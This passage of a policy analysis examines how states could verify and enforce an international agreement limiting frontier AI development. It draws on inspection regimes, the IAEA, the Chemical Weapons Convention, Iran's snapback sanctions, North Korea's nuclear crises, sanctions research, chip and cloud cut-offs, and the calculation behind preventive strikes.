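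These methods are also at an early stage. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes Chinese and Western researchers, describes approaches based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. It says that they vary in maturity and need more research and testing. Daley cites work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow tasks, but does not think it shows that a whole inspection system could withstand a hostile government.

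Most of the designs assume a declared data centre where B has let someone install the equipment, so they would not help much with the undeclared building. A could offer a more limited visit there. If the building is a cryptocurrency mine, inspectors from a neutral country would only need to walk through one hall and look at the machines, which would reveal almost nothing B needs to protect. If it is a military data centre doing permitted work, B could cover the screens and let the inspectors count the chips. Using neutral inspectors would not guarantee that B's secrets stay safe, since the CIA penetrated a UN team. Such concessions can also weaken inspections too much. The Heritage Foundation's *Disarming Iraq* complained in 2002 that Iraq had repeatedly renegotiated the rules until the inspections were much less effective.

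But a refusal would be more informative if the offer were reasonable. If only 10 per cent of innocent states would turn down the narrower visit, while 90 per cent of guilty ones still would, B's refusal would raise A's estimate from 5 per cent to about 32 per cent instead of 7. That might justify suspending some chip sales, but hardly an attack. This reasoning holds only if an innocent B believes in the protections offered, and by 1998 Saddam had good reason to distrust such protections.

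## Who decides that a violation has happened

Suppose B has turned down a reasonable offer of a limited visit, and A now thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that B has a secret project. B denies it. An agreement needs a rule about whose judgement counts. When the evidence is this ambiguous, many governments will prefer not to take sides, so how the rule treats abstentions matters a lot.

The table shows what would happen under four rules in a hypothetical council of 41 states, the size of the one that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention. Twelve members support A, 12 support B and 17 abstain.

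| Rule | What the council has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each party judges for itself | nothing | A may act |
| An inspectorate reports to a political body | find a violation, by a majority of those voting | tied vote, so no finding |
| A vote is needed to block an inspection | block it, with 31 votes | the inspection goes ahead |
| Penalties return unless a vote prevents them | keep them suspended, with A able to veto | the penalties return |

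With the same evidence and the same votes, B wins by default under the second rule and A wins under the other three.

### Each party judges for itself

Bilateral treaties usually leave the two governments to judge whether a violation has happened. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. When bilateral treaties used inspectors, the inspectors came from the other party 95 per cent of the time. The two governments may discuss a suspicion in a joint commission, but if they still disagree, no outside body settles the matter.

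Under this rule, A has to persuade only its own leaders and any allies whose help it needs. It can act quickly and keep its sources secret. B can make evidence harder to gather by denying access, but neither B nor anyone else can block A's decision. The lack of an outside check is a serious weakness if A's evidence is poor or if A wants an excuse to leave the agreement. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think that a neutral inspectorate's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

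### An inspectorate that reports to governments

The IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate that worked in Iraq, separates inspection from the decision that a violation has happened. Its inspectors report to the Director General, who reports to a Board of 35 governments. The Board can find a state in non-compliance by a majority of those voting, and then reports the non-compliance to the UN Security Council.

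The burden of proof falls partly on the inspected state. Under the standard IAEA inspection agreement, the agency's Board can report a state without finding a bomb programme, as long as the agency "is not able to verify" that no nuclear material has gone missing. Governments have been slow to use this power. An Iranian opposition group exposed a secret enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002, and inspectors soon confirmed that Iran had broken its reporting obligations for years. But France, Germany and Britain were negotiating with Iran and preferred to delay the referral. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it in February 2006. The Security Council imposed its first sanctions that December, more than four years after the exposure.

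The Security Council may also take no action on a referral. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that a building in Syria, which Israel had bombed in 2007, was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to report Syria to the Security Council. Russia and China opposed any action, and the Council took none. The accused state can therefore delay inspectors, a majority of the Board can decline to act, and any of the Council's five permanent members can veto the penalty.

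### A vote to block an inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention makes it much harder to stop an inspection. Any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the accused has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can block the request only if, within 12 hours, three-quarters of its 41 members vote that it is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that vote.

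Once inspectors arrive, the accused has both the right and the duty to make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying. It can still protect secrets by covering equipment or negotiating which rooms the inspectors enter. It also has up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country to let them into the site. With the minimum 12 hours' notice, that makes five days, which is long enough for the three-day training run in the earlier examples to finish.

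No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, although several have accused others of violations. An accuser has good reasons not to request one. It may have to reveal what it knows to direct inspectors to the right place. If they find nothing, the accused looks innocent, and the convention's Executive Council may ask whether the accuser should pay for the visit. The accused can also retaliate with a request of its own. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that governments have not requested these inspections against violators backed by a great power.

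Governments have used milder procedures instead. After the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, 45 states sent Russia formal questions in 2021 under the same article of the convention. Russia denied responsibility and replied with its own questions. The right to a challenge inspection may still deter some violations, but nobody can tell how many, and potential violators can see that no one has used it in nearly three decades.

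### Penalties that return by default

In 2015, Security Council Resolution 2231 endorsed a deal in which Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The negotiators expected that Russia or China might veto new sanctions if Iran cheated, so they created a procedure known as snapback. Any state in the deal could notify the Council of an issue that it believed to be "significant non-performance". The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that decision.

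The accuser only had to say it believed Iran had violated the agreement. To avoid the sanctions, Iran would have needed nine of the UN Security Council's 15 votes and no veto.

The United States tried to use snapback in 2020, two years after leaving the deal. It argued that it was still a participant because the resolution named it as one. Thirteen of the 15 Council members disagreed, and most governments acted as if the sanctions had not returned.

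France, Germany and Britain, which had stayed in the deal, gave notice on 28 August 2025. Their power to do so was due to expire on 18 October. They offered a delay if Iran resumed talks, readmitted inspectors and accounted for its highly enriched uranium, but the two sides did not agree. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received only four votes. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also received four, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

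Iran, Russia and China called the snapback invalid. They said the Europeans had skipped steps in the deal's dispute procedure and had broken the deal themselves by keeping sanctions they should have lifted in 2023. The Europeans replied that they had started the dispute procedure in January 2020, after Iran began exceeding the limits. In October 2025 Iran, Russia and China declared that Resolution 2231 had expired. Snapback had kept Russia and China from vetoing the return of sanctions, but it could not make them enforce sanctions they did not recognise.

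This dispute arose even though the main facts were public. Iran had openly enriched uranium to 60 per cent, far above the deal's limit of 3.67 per cent, and argued that it was entitled to do so because the United States had left the deal. If an accused state also denied the violation, other states would have one more reason to call the penalties invalid.

To use snapback in an AI agreement, the United States would first have to suspend its chip export controls. China might then stockpile chips, which would weaken the penalty of restoring the controls and make monitoring harder.

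### Evidence that the accuser can't show

All of these procedures work better if the accuser shares what it knows. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), by the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, explains why it often doesn't. A state with intelligence about a violation may want to publish it to win support for a response, but publication can reveal how the state obtained it. The violator can then arrest the informant, change its codes or move the equipment, and the accuser loses its means of detecting the next violation.

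A could probably publish a satellite picture of the cooling towers at the building in B with little risk. The informant's report of AI chips is more useful evidence but far more dangerous to reveal. If 30 people knew about the delivery but only five knew its date, publishing the date would narrow B's search for the informant to those five. If A withholds the report, it is asking other states to impose penalties over a building that, as far as they can tell, could be a cryptocurrency mine.

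Carnegie and Carson propose giving the evidence to an international organisation that can keep it secret, check it and act on it. They find that after the IAEA improved its protection of intelligence, states shared more with it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The agency gained other powers in the same period, so it is hard to say how much of the fall came from better secrecy. American satellite photographs had already helped persuade the IAEA's Board to demand special inspections in North Korea in 1993.

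This solution puts the accused at a disadvantage. In 2008 the IAEA questioned Iran about documents, supplied by other governments, that appeared to describe work on a warhead. Iran called them forgeries, and the agency was not authorised to give Iran copies of many of them. An innocent state would have had trouble answering such evidence. Carnegie and Carson also warn that the arrangement gives influence to the states with the best intelligence. Those states can choose which suspicions to share, and they have little reason to pass on evidence that clears a rival.

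### What the draft treaty allows

The 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues combines several of these rules. It creates an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, and a technical body that coordinates monitoring. The Council approves challenge inspections and makes all "proactive" decisions by consensus. Each Council member can also veto the technical body's decisions.

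Scher and colleagues say they modelled their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but this voting rule is nearly the opposite of the convention's. An inspection under the convention goes ahead unless 31 states object, whereas the draft appears to let the United States or China stop an inspection of itself by voting no.

The draft is much more favourable to the accuser on two other points. First, it assumes that any unauthorised AI development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so the accuser has to show what the accused did but not why. Second, any party may take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware, if there is "credible evidence" that a state is breaking the main limits or is about to. The draft does not say how likely a violation has to be, and the party that wants to act is the first to judge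 whether its evidence is credible.

The draft requires such actions to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, they should follow milder steps such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. The acting state must publish what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and it may not seek territory or regime change. The other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these conditions. The Council reviews each action afterwards.

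States outside the agreement face the same measures with fewer protections. The dispute procedure covers only parties, so a non-party has no right to be asked for an explanation first. A state can withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it must give up or disable its large chip clusters, and it remains subject to Protective Actions. Under international law, a treaty generally can't bind a state that hasn't accepted it, so the draft also cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That right applies "if an armed attack occurs", and a state accused of a secret training run would surely deny having carried out an attack.

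The second version of the draft replaces the numbers in its main training limits with named thresholds, but it does not substantively change the dispute procedure or Protective Actions.

### One report, step by step

Suppose A and B are the two Council members, and A reports the building under this procedure. The table shows who could stall each step.

| Step | The accused | A veto holder | An accuser with secret sources |
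|---|---|---|---|
| A notifies B, the Council and the technical body's director | | | may stay silent to protect the informant |
| B acknowledges within 36 hours and explains within 5 days | repeats that the building is a cryptocurrency mine | | |
| The Council tries to clarify the facts | gives incomplete records | B refuses to order further study | withholds the report about the chips |
| The Council approves a challenge inspection | | B votes no | can't justify the request without the report |
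| Inspectors visit | delays entry or moves the chips | | can't tell them exactly where to look |
| The Council rules and chooses a penalty | disputes the evidence | B votes no | can't answer B's objections in full |
| A takes Protective Action alone | | | struggles to win support for it |
| The Council reviews A's action | | A blocks a finding against itself | says its evidence is too secret to share |
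| The coalition certifies that the threat has ended | can't prove that nothing is hidden | A blocks the certificate | won't say what would satisfy it |

Even the first step is awkward for A, because A has to share its concern with a Council on which B sits. The technical body promises to protect confidential information, but B helps appoint its director, so A has good reason not to trust it with secrets about B.

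B's veto would probably stop the process at the fourth step. A could then drop the matter, impose sanctions of its own or take Protective Action. If B were a smaller state outside the Council, a friendly Council member could use its veto on B's behalf. Adding members to the Council would make this more likely, since each would have a veto.

The vetoes also protect A. If A attacked the building and it turned out to be a cryptocurrency mine, A could block the Council from finding the attack unjustified. A could also refuse to certify that B's supposed project had ended, although the draft lets A stop whenever it decides the threat has passed.

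Scher and colleagues set short deadlines, hoping that parties will wait for a ruling before acting. But the dispute article sets no deadline for the Council itself, and B's five days to explain are already longer than the three-day run. Scher and colleagues also concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. This is a fair defence of the vetoes, since neither great power would be likely to sign without one.

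The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule would not work with only two Council members, because if the accused could not vote, the accuser would approve its own requests. It might work better to let each side demand a fixed number of inspections a year that the other had no right to refuse. Each side would then have a reason to save its inspections for serious suspicions, and would know the limit on how much it could be made to reveal.

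### Consequences agreed in advance

Several recent proposals try to settle the response before anyone is accused. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) recommends writing treaty texts with agreed red lines now, so that governments could adopt them quickly after a crisis. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a list of early warning signs that would lead both sides to slow or pause specified kinds of development. The signs include AI systems doing a fast-growing share of AI research and unusual jumps in the use of computing power. Daley wants the parties to define a significant breach in advance and attach graduated consequences to it, from closer inspection to the loss of market access.

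Parties that agree on the penalty can still disagree about whether a breach happened. Daley accepts that no technical method can decide who should judge ambiguous evidence. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would have unusual patterns in computing trigger inspections automatically, so that nobody has to make an accusation. This would help with the problem of powerful patrons, but somebody would still have to decide which patterns should trigger an inspection, and a hidden site might send no data.

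*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that unambiguous tests for when to relax limits are generally less accurate than ambiguous ones. The same problem applies to triggers for penalties. An undeclared cluster of 17 H100s clearly breaches the draft treaty but poses little danger, whereas judging whether a research programme is dangerous takes expertise and leaves room for dispute.

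Whether any of this would bind a great power depends on who has to carry out the penalty. B can refuse a penalty that requires it to pause its own projects or admit more inspectors. It can't stop A and its allies from closing their markets, but they may decide the cost is too high.

Only penalties built into the equipment avoid both problems. Ammann's *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* describes chips with a secure processor that could block computations the parties had agreed to forbid. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options left out of their draft, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters. Neither method would affect older chips hidden before the agreement began. A switch would also let A cripple B's AI industry over a false alarm or during an unrelated crisis.

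B might reasonably refuse to sign on those terms. Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and a switch controlled by the United States could quickly do that. The American government also seems reluctant to be bound. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, told Fox News that China had "already rejected" a slowdown and that the United States should not "hand the whole ball game to China", according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

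## Threats, cut-offs and rewards in North Korea

Once A decides that B is probably breaking the agreement, A still has to get B to stop. It can threaten B, cut off something B needs, or offer B a reward for stopping. Between 1992 and 2006, the United States tried all of these on North Korea in response to three suspicions about hidden nuclear work. Two suspicions turned out to be largely right and one wrong, and the United States handled each differently.

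### Why pressure needs a promise

A threat works only if the target believes it can escape the penalty by obeying. "One more step and I shoot" stops people only if they believe they will be safe standing still. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book on military threats, argues that this implied promise of safety is easier to believe in deterrence than in compellence. The target of deterrence sees the promise kept every day that it stands still and nobody shoots. The target of compellence has to give something up first, and it can't be sure that the other side won't then ask for more.

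Compellence also limits the kind of pressure A can use. A usually has to start the pressure and keep it up until B complies, so A must be able to endure its own losses for that long. A must also set a deadline that B can meet and be able to stop the pressure when B complies. If A wants lasting good behaviour, it must be able to start the pressure again.

Cutting off supplies meets these conditions better than bombing does. Schelling compares it to a landlord who turns off the water instead of throwing the tenant out. Little happens on the first day, and the tenant decides when to leave. In June 1945, French troops were occupying part of northern Italy against American wishes. President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left the Aosta Valley, and the French withdrew.

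Four years earlier, an American oil embargo had ended in war. Japan got about 80 per cent of its oil from the United States when Washington imposed the embargo in 1941, and Japan attacked the United States that December. Pauly, in *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, blames a lack of assurance that concessions would end the embargo. Japanese diplomats offered concessions in August and September, but Roosevelt responded with new conditions, and in November his government added ten more demands. Japan's leaders concluded that the embargo would continue whatever they did. Pauly accepts that no theory of coercion fully explains why a fanatical government started such a hopeless war.

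Pauly gives three reasons why A's promise of restraint can fail even when A means it. A may have attached several demands to one penalty, so B gets no relief by meeting only one. A's allies or its own legislature may keep punishing B anyway. Or B's concessions may reveal something that makes A demand more. This last risk is a particular problem when B has a hidden project, because B can't give it up without admitting that it exists.

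Pauly finds that it helps to show the target how much its accuser already knows. Before Libya gave up its weapons programmes in 2003, American and British officials privately shared with it what they had learned by penetrating the network that supplied it. This is hard for an accuser that needs to protect its sources.

### 1992–1994: plutonium that did not match the records

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985 but did not accept full inspections until April 1992. It then declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and showed inspectors less than 100 grams. Plutonium forms inside a reactor's fuel, and a reprocessing plant must separate it before anyone can use it in a bomb.

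Inspectors can check such a story in a laboratory. One form of plutonium slowly decays into americium, so the amount of americium in a sample shows roughly when the plutonium was last purified. The plutonium and the leftover waste should also match, since they come from the same fuel, but North Korea's did not. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, reports that the agency's analyses pointed to several rounds of separation. The analyses could not show whether North Korea had grams or kilograms of undeclared plutonium, and a bomb takes several kilograms.

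North Korea offered an innocent explanation for one discrepancy. In a paper published by the United Nations (1995), it said that scientists had poured solution from an early experiment into the waste tank in 1975. It also claimed that the inspectors had admitted they might have made a calculation error.

More waste samples might have settled the question. American satellite images showed two undeclared structures of the type used to store nuclear waste, which North Korea had tried to hide with trees and other camouflage. According to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), inspectors briefly visited one of them in September 1992 and saw a one-storey building. They later received information that it had another floor below ground. North Korea would not let them return, because the building was a military site and the agency was using information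 from a third party.

On 9 February 1993 the agency formally demanded access to both sites, the first time it had tried to use its right to a special inspection at an undeclared location. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the NPT. It said it would not change its mind until the United States stopped threatening it with nuclear weapons and the agency became impartial again. American and South Korean forces had just resumed a large joint exercise, which probably made any promise of restraint less convincing.

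The agency reported North Korea to the UN Security Council, which only invited it to comply. In June 1993 American diplomats persuaded North Korea to suspend its withdrawal from the treaty one day before it took effect. But in May 1994 North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon, in such disorder that inspectors could no longer use them to work out how much plutonium it had made earlier. The rods had been the best remaining evidence of that, and North Korea could now extract much more plutonium from them. Dawn's *Clinton almost attacked N.Korea* reports that William Perry, US defence secretary at the time, and his assistant secretary Ashton Carter later estimated that the rods could have yielded enough plutonium for about six bombs within a few months.

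Perry had a plan to destroy the facility with cruise missiles and stealth aircraft. He thought it would work without spreading radiation, but he expected North Korea to attack South Korea in return, he told the Los Angeles Times (*Former Defense Secretary William Perry on why we didn’t go to war*, 2017). The Pentagon estimated that winning the war would involve 52,000 American casualties in the first three months, according to The Week's *Pentagon documents reveal how America once planned for a nuclear war*. South Korea's defence minister told Perry that a new war would be 100 times worse than the last one, according to records published by the National Security Archive.

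On 16 June the United States proposed sanctions that would tighten in stages. North Korea repeated that sanctions would mean war. Former president Jimmy Carter then went to Pyongyang and returned with an outline of a deal, which the two governments signed in October 1994 as the Agreed Framework.

North Korea agreed to freeze its reactor, its reprocessing plant and two larger reactors under construction, with inspectors present. In return, it would receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and eventually two modern power reactors, worth about $4 billion and less suitable for making weapons. Washington also promised formal assurances that it would not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. Inspectors could not visit the two suspected waste sites until much of the reactor project was finished, which Fischer expected to take at least five to seven years.

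The United States in effect accepted a possible past violation to prevent a larger future one. The CIA thought North Korea might already have enough plutonium for one or two bombs. The smaller of the two unfinished reactors, due for completion in 1995, could have produced enough plutonium for five to ten more bombs a year. American critics complained that the deal rewarded North Korea for stopping something it should never have started, and that other states would copy it. Fischer notes that none of these critics seemed to have a credible alternative.

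People who took part in the crisis or studied it disagree about what worked. Perry said in 2017 that Washington had "really meant it" when it said it would not permit a North Korean bomb (Philstar, 2017). Arms Control Association's *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis* argues that the United States tried coercion for nearly three years without success, then tried cooperation and got a deal. The timing fits both accounts, because North Korea came to terms when the danger of war was highest, which was also when it had its first serious offer.

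### 1998–1999: an empty tunnel

In the summer of 1998, satellite photographs and other intelligence suggested that North Korea was digging an underground site at Kumchang-ri to process plutonium in secret, which would have violated the Agreed Framework. The United States asked to see inside, and North Korea demanded $300 million. Washington refused but agreed in March 1999 to increase food aid sharply, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Send Top-Level Delegation to N. Korea*. Washington insisted that the food was purely humanitarian and also offered a pilot project to grow potatoes.

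Fourteen American specialists spent 20 to 22 May at the site, according to the State Department statement reproduced in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). They found a large complex of empty tunnels, most of them still bare rock. According to a summary by FAS, an American scientists' organisation, the US government's technical review concluded that the site was unsuitable for a plutonium reactor and poorly designed for reprocessing. A second team found the site unchanged a year later.

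North Korea had about nine months to move things out before the visit, and the Arms Control Association reported that questions remained about whether it had done so. The unfinished rock made it unlikely that a reactor had ever stood there, but nobody could say what the tunnels were for.

Still, the suspicion ended without sanctions or a strike, and the freeze at Yongbyon continued. In return for access, the United States gave food to a country in famine, and it suffered some embarrassment. North Korea's news agency said the visit had shown the suspicions of "conservative hardline Congressmen" to be totally unfounded, according to the Acronym Institute. Rewarding access also gives a state a reason to dig more suspicious tunnels, once it learns that it can trade inspections for aid. But punishing North Korea for an empty tunnel would have done much more harm.

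The same month, Perry and Carter took a broader offer to Pyongyang. If North Korea verifiably gave up its nuclear and missile programmes, the United States would affirm that it had no hostile intent and help dismantle the facilities. Otherwise the United States, Japan and South Korea would use every kind of pressure, including some that risked war. Over the next two years North Korea suspended tests of long-range missiles and held its first summit with South Korea.

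### 2002: the right accusation and the wrong programme

Meanwhile, North Korea was buying equipment for a second way to make a bomb, using centrifuges to enrich uranium. Centrifuges need neither a reactor nor a reprocessing plant, so they are much easier to hide. In October 2002 the American diplomat James Kelly went to Pyongyang and accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme. The Americans said North Korean officials admitted it, but North Korea later denied both the admission and the programme.

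The United States and its partners decided on 14 November to stop the oil deliveries. Events then moved quickly:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2002 | North Korea announces that it will restart the reactor, removes the agency's seals and cameras, and expels the inspectors |
| January 2003 | It withdraws from the NPT |
| February 2003 | It restarts the reactor |
| January 2004 | Visiting American scientists find that the 8,000 fuel rods have gone from their storage pool |
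| Spring 2005 | American satellites detect less activity at the reactor, probably because North Korea has shut it down, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005) |
| 9 October 2006 | North Korea tests a plutonium bomb with a yield of less than a kiloton |

In January 2003, Perry and Carter warned in *The Crisis Last Time*, published in The New York Times, that the rods held enough plutonium for about five bombs and that North Korea could extract it within weeks.

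North Korea did have an enrichment programme. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, wrote in 2006 that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had supplied it with nearly two dozen centrifuges. In November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall at Yongbyon that it said contained 2,000 centrifuges. The programme's progress by 2002 is much less clear. In November 2002 the CIA told Congress that North Korea was building a plant that could produce enough uranium for two or more bombs a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade. By 2007 American intelligence agencies still had high confidence that North Korea had tried to acquire the technology, but some had only moderate confidence that the effort was continuing.

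Defenders of the American response say that the United States had to confront North Korea for cheating. The Agreed Framework committed North Korea to carry out an earlier agreement with South Korea that banned enrichment plants. North Korea had bought centrifuges while receiving free oil, so more oil was unlikely to change its mind. Continuing the shipments would have taught other states that they could take a reward for freezing one programme and put their effort into another. A working enrichment plant would also have made the plutonium freeze much less valuable in time. On this view, North Korea was responsible for restarting the reactor, and the United States had only stopped supplying oil under an agreement that North Korea had already broken.

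Critics reply that the penalty freed North Korea to resume its more dangerous programme. In 2002 the fuel rods were in sealed storage under inspection, and the uranium bomb was years away even by the CIA's estimate. Cutting off the oil did not affect the centrifuges, but it ended the deal that kept the rods in storage. The United States had also been slow to do its part. Workers poured the first concrete for the promised reactors only in August 2002, a year before the reactors were originally due to be finished. Some officials wanted the deal to fail. John Bolton, then the State Department's senior arms control official, later described the intelligence as the hammer he had been looking for to shatter the deal.

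North Korea did cheat, as in the first reading, but the second reading is right that the response was poorly chosen. North Korea received the oil in exchange for the plutonium freeze, so stopping it was a poor penalty for breaking a different promise. The United States also demanded that North Korea dismantle the enrichment programme before negotiations, after President Bush had named the country as part of an "axis of evil". North Korea could reasonably doubt that complying would bring relief.

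A better response is harder to identify. Washington could not ask for another visit like the one to Kumchang-ri, because it did not know where the centrifuges were. If the freeze had continued, North Korea might have built uranium bombs under its cover, but it would probably have needed more time, and the inspectors would have stayed at Yongbyon.

An AI agreement could fail in the same way. Suppose B keeps a million chips at declared, monitored sites and A suspects it of hiding 10,000 more. If A responds by suspending the whole agreement, B can expel the inspectors and use a hundred times as many chips as A suspected it of hiding. A would do better to withdraw a benefit that it was not providing in exchange for monitoring the declared sites.

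### How often sanctions change a policy

North Korea is a single, unusually isolated country. The best-known attempt to count results across many cases is by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. Their 1990 study covered 115 uses of economic sanctions since 1914 and counted 40 successes, or about 34 per cent. They gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the target met the demand and one for how much the sanctions contributed, and counted a case as a success if the scores multiplied to 9 or more. A partial concession could therefore count, even if other pressure had helped to produce it.

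In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes and accepted only five. He thought force, or the threat of it, had settled 18 of them, and he found no sign of the demanded concession in another eight. Six were not economic sanctions by his definition, and three were unclear. That left a success rate of under 5 per cent.

Elliott replied that Pape had asked whether sanctions could replace military force, whereas she and her co-authors had asked whether sanctions helped alongside other measures. Pape's question matters to A if sanctions are meant to make a strike unnecessary, and Elliott's if they are one part of a wider effort.

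Later counts have not settled the dispute. The 2007 edition of the Hufbauer study, with 204 cases, again reported a success rate of 34 per cent. Sanctions succeeded about half the time when the demand was modest, but between a fifth and a third of the time when it was larger, such as regime change or an end to a military campaign. In the Global Sanctions Data Base, which covers 729 cases from 1950 to 2016, success rates rose until 1995 and then fell, though the database relies heavily on what governments said about the results.

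Most of these figures count only the sanctions that governments imposed, so they miss cases where the threat was enough. Suppose 100 governments are tempted to start a secret weapons programme and the threat of sanctions stops 70 of them. The other 30 go ahead, and sanctions make 10 of those give up. Counting only imposed sanctions would give a success rate of one in three, although the policy worked in 80 cases out of 100. Nicholas Miller argued in 2014 that something like this happened with nuclear weapons. He found that since the late 1970s, the threat of American sanctions had discouraged states that depended on the United States from starting programmes, so the United States mostly imposed sanctions on states that were harder to influence.

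This suggests that, in an AI agreement, A should value sanctions mainly as a threat made in advance. Once B has started a secret project, that threat has already failed, and giving up the project would be a large concession that A could not easily verify. Most past sanctions concerned things that outsiders could see, such as an invasion or an imprisoned opposition, so even the lower success rates may be too optimistic for hidden violations.

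### Chips and rented computing as a penalty

Cutting off chip sales looks like the natural penalty under an AI agreement because it would hurt AI development more than a general trade embargo would, but it would leave B with the chips it already has. Suppose B owns a million H100-equivalents and adds 50,000 a month. The table shows how much less computing power B would have after a complete halt in imports than if sales had continued, assuming it has no stockpile and no chips are smuggled in.

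| Share of new chips that B imports | After 3 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% less | 30% less | 44% less |
| 50% | 7% less | 19% less | 27% less |
| 20% | 3% less | 8% less | 11% less |

The cut-off would have no effect on a training run that takes days or weeks, and little effect on a secret project that already had its chips. Over two years it could hold back B's whole AI industry, and B's leaders might give up a small project to prevent that.

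Cutting off rented computing would work much faster than cutting off chip imports, because a provider could disconnect a customer within hours. As of May 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent American-designed chips in data centres abroad. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 B200 chips through a Japanese provider. If each B200 does the work of about 2.3 H100s, Tencent gained roughly 34,000 H100-equivalents, enough to reach the draft treaty's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP in under a day. In the example above, losing 100,000 rented H100-equivalents would immediately hurt B as much as two and a half months without chip imports, even if B imported 80 per cent of its new chips.

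Even small rentals can be enough to break a strict limit. Tan thinks the 2,300 Blackwell chips that a Shanghai start-up used through an Indonesian data centre were far too few to train a new frontier model. But by the same conversion, a developer using them could break the draft treaty's ban in less than a week.

A can reverse both penalties, which is an advantage over sabotage or bombing. It can reconnect rented chips as quickly as it cut them off and resume sales, although B would need many months to make up the lost deliveries. American chip companies and foreign data centres would want their customers back, so B would have some reason to believe A would lift the penalty. A penalty written into law would be harder to lift than a licensing decision, because the government would need the legislature's consent.

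B's own response may not be reversible. A company that has rewritten its software for Chinese chips has little reason to return to American ones. Tan warns that Washington can use a cloud cut-off "only once", and that it might push Beijing to become independent even faster. China already requires its technology companies to use more home-made chips, and it responded unenthusiastically when the Trump administration offered Nvidia's H200. As China imports a smaller share of its chips, it moves down the table, and the same cut-off does less damage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly expect threats to sabotage AI projects to slow progress for a while but not stop it, because chips and algorithms go on improving elsewhere.

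A government that restricts access in advance also can't use that restriction later as a penalty. Washington has partly lost this option by restricting chip sales. Supporters of cloud controls argue that they would give the government more leverage, because Chinese companies that couldn't rent the best chips would want export licences more. That may be true in a trade negotiation, but the controls would leave Washington with less to withhold if China broke an AI agreement.

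China can retaliate, too. When the United States extended its export controls in 2025 to the subsidiaries of Chinese companies already under them, China restricted exports of rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets. American weapons makers need these magnets, and China makes 93 per cent of the world's supply. The two governments then suspended the measures for a year. By Schelling's reasoning, A would have to endure this kind of retaliation for as long as it kept up the pressure.

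The truce would also make it hard for China to believe that keeping an AI agreement was enough to restore its access to chips. Washington had used its control over chips to get rare earths, and it might next use it in disputes over tariffs or Taiwan. Pauly describes this problem, which arises when several demands are attached to one penalty. A could reduce it by setting aside some chip or cloud access that depended only on the AI agreement.

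Rented computing would suit that purpose better than chips, because B keeps the chips it has bought even if A later stops selling. A could offer B a fixed amount of computing each month for permitted work, much as North Korea received its oil in instalments, and withhold the next month's supply if B refused an inspection. The provider could also watch for forbidden training runs. Tan points out that American law already lets intelligence agencies collect information on foreigners from US cloud companies, which gives Washington a good reason to keep Chinese customers connected but also gives Beijing a good reason to refuse the offer.

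## Sabotage and preventive strikes on suspected sites

If A thinks B's leaders will not give up a secret project under pressure, or will finish it before the pressure works, A may prefer to destroy the project. B would then not have to admit that it existed.

The case for destroying a suspected site depends on four assumptions: A has correctly identified a site that holds a forbidden project, an attack can destroy the parts that matter, rebuilding would take long enough for the delay to be worthwhile, and B would not respond by starting again in secret on a larger scale.

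A plan to attack can be poor even when each assumption behind it looks reasonable. Suppose B is guilty, and A estimates an 80 per cent chance of destroying the important equipment, a 70 per cent chance that the delay will be long enough, and a 60 per cent chance that B will not respond with a bigger secret programme. The attack then achieves its purpose about 34 per cent of the time. In the earlier example, A lost 100 from a missed violation, and an average of 45 from a response that carried a 10 per cent chance of war. Even if A is certain of B's guilt, the attack prevents an average loss of only about 34, which is less than 45. If the loss from a missed violation were 1,000, A should attack once the probability of guilt passed about 13 per cent.

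### Why a state might attack without proof

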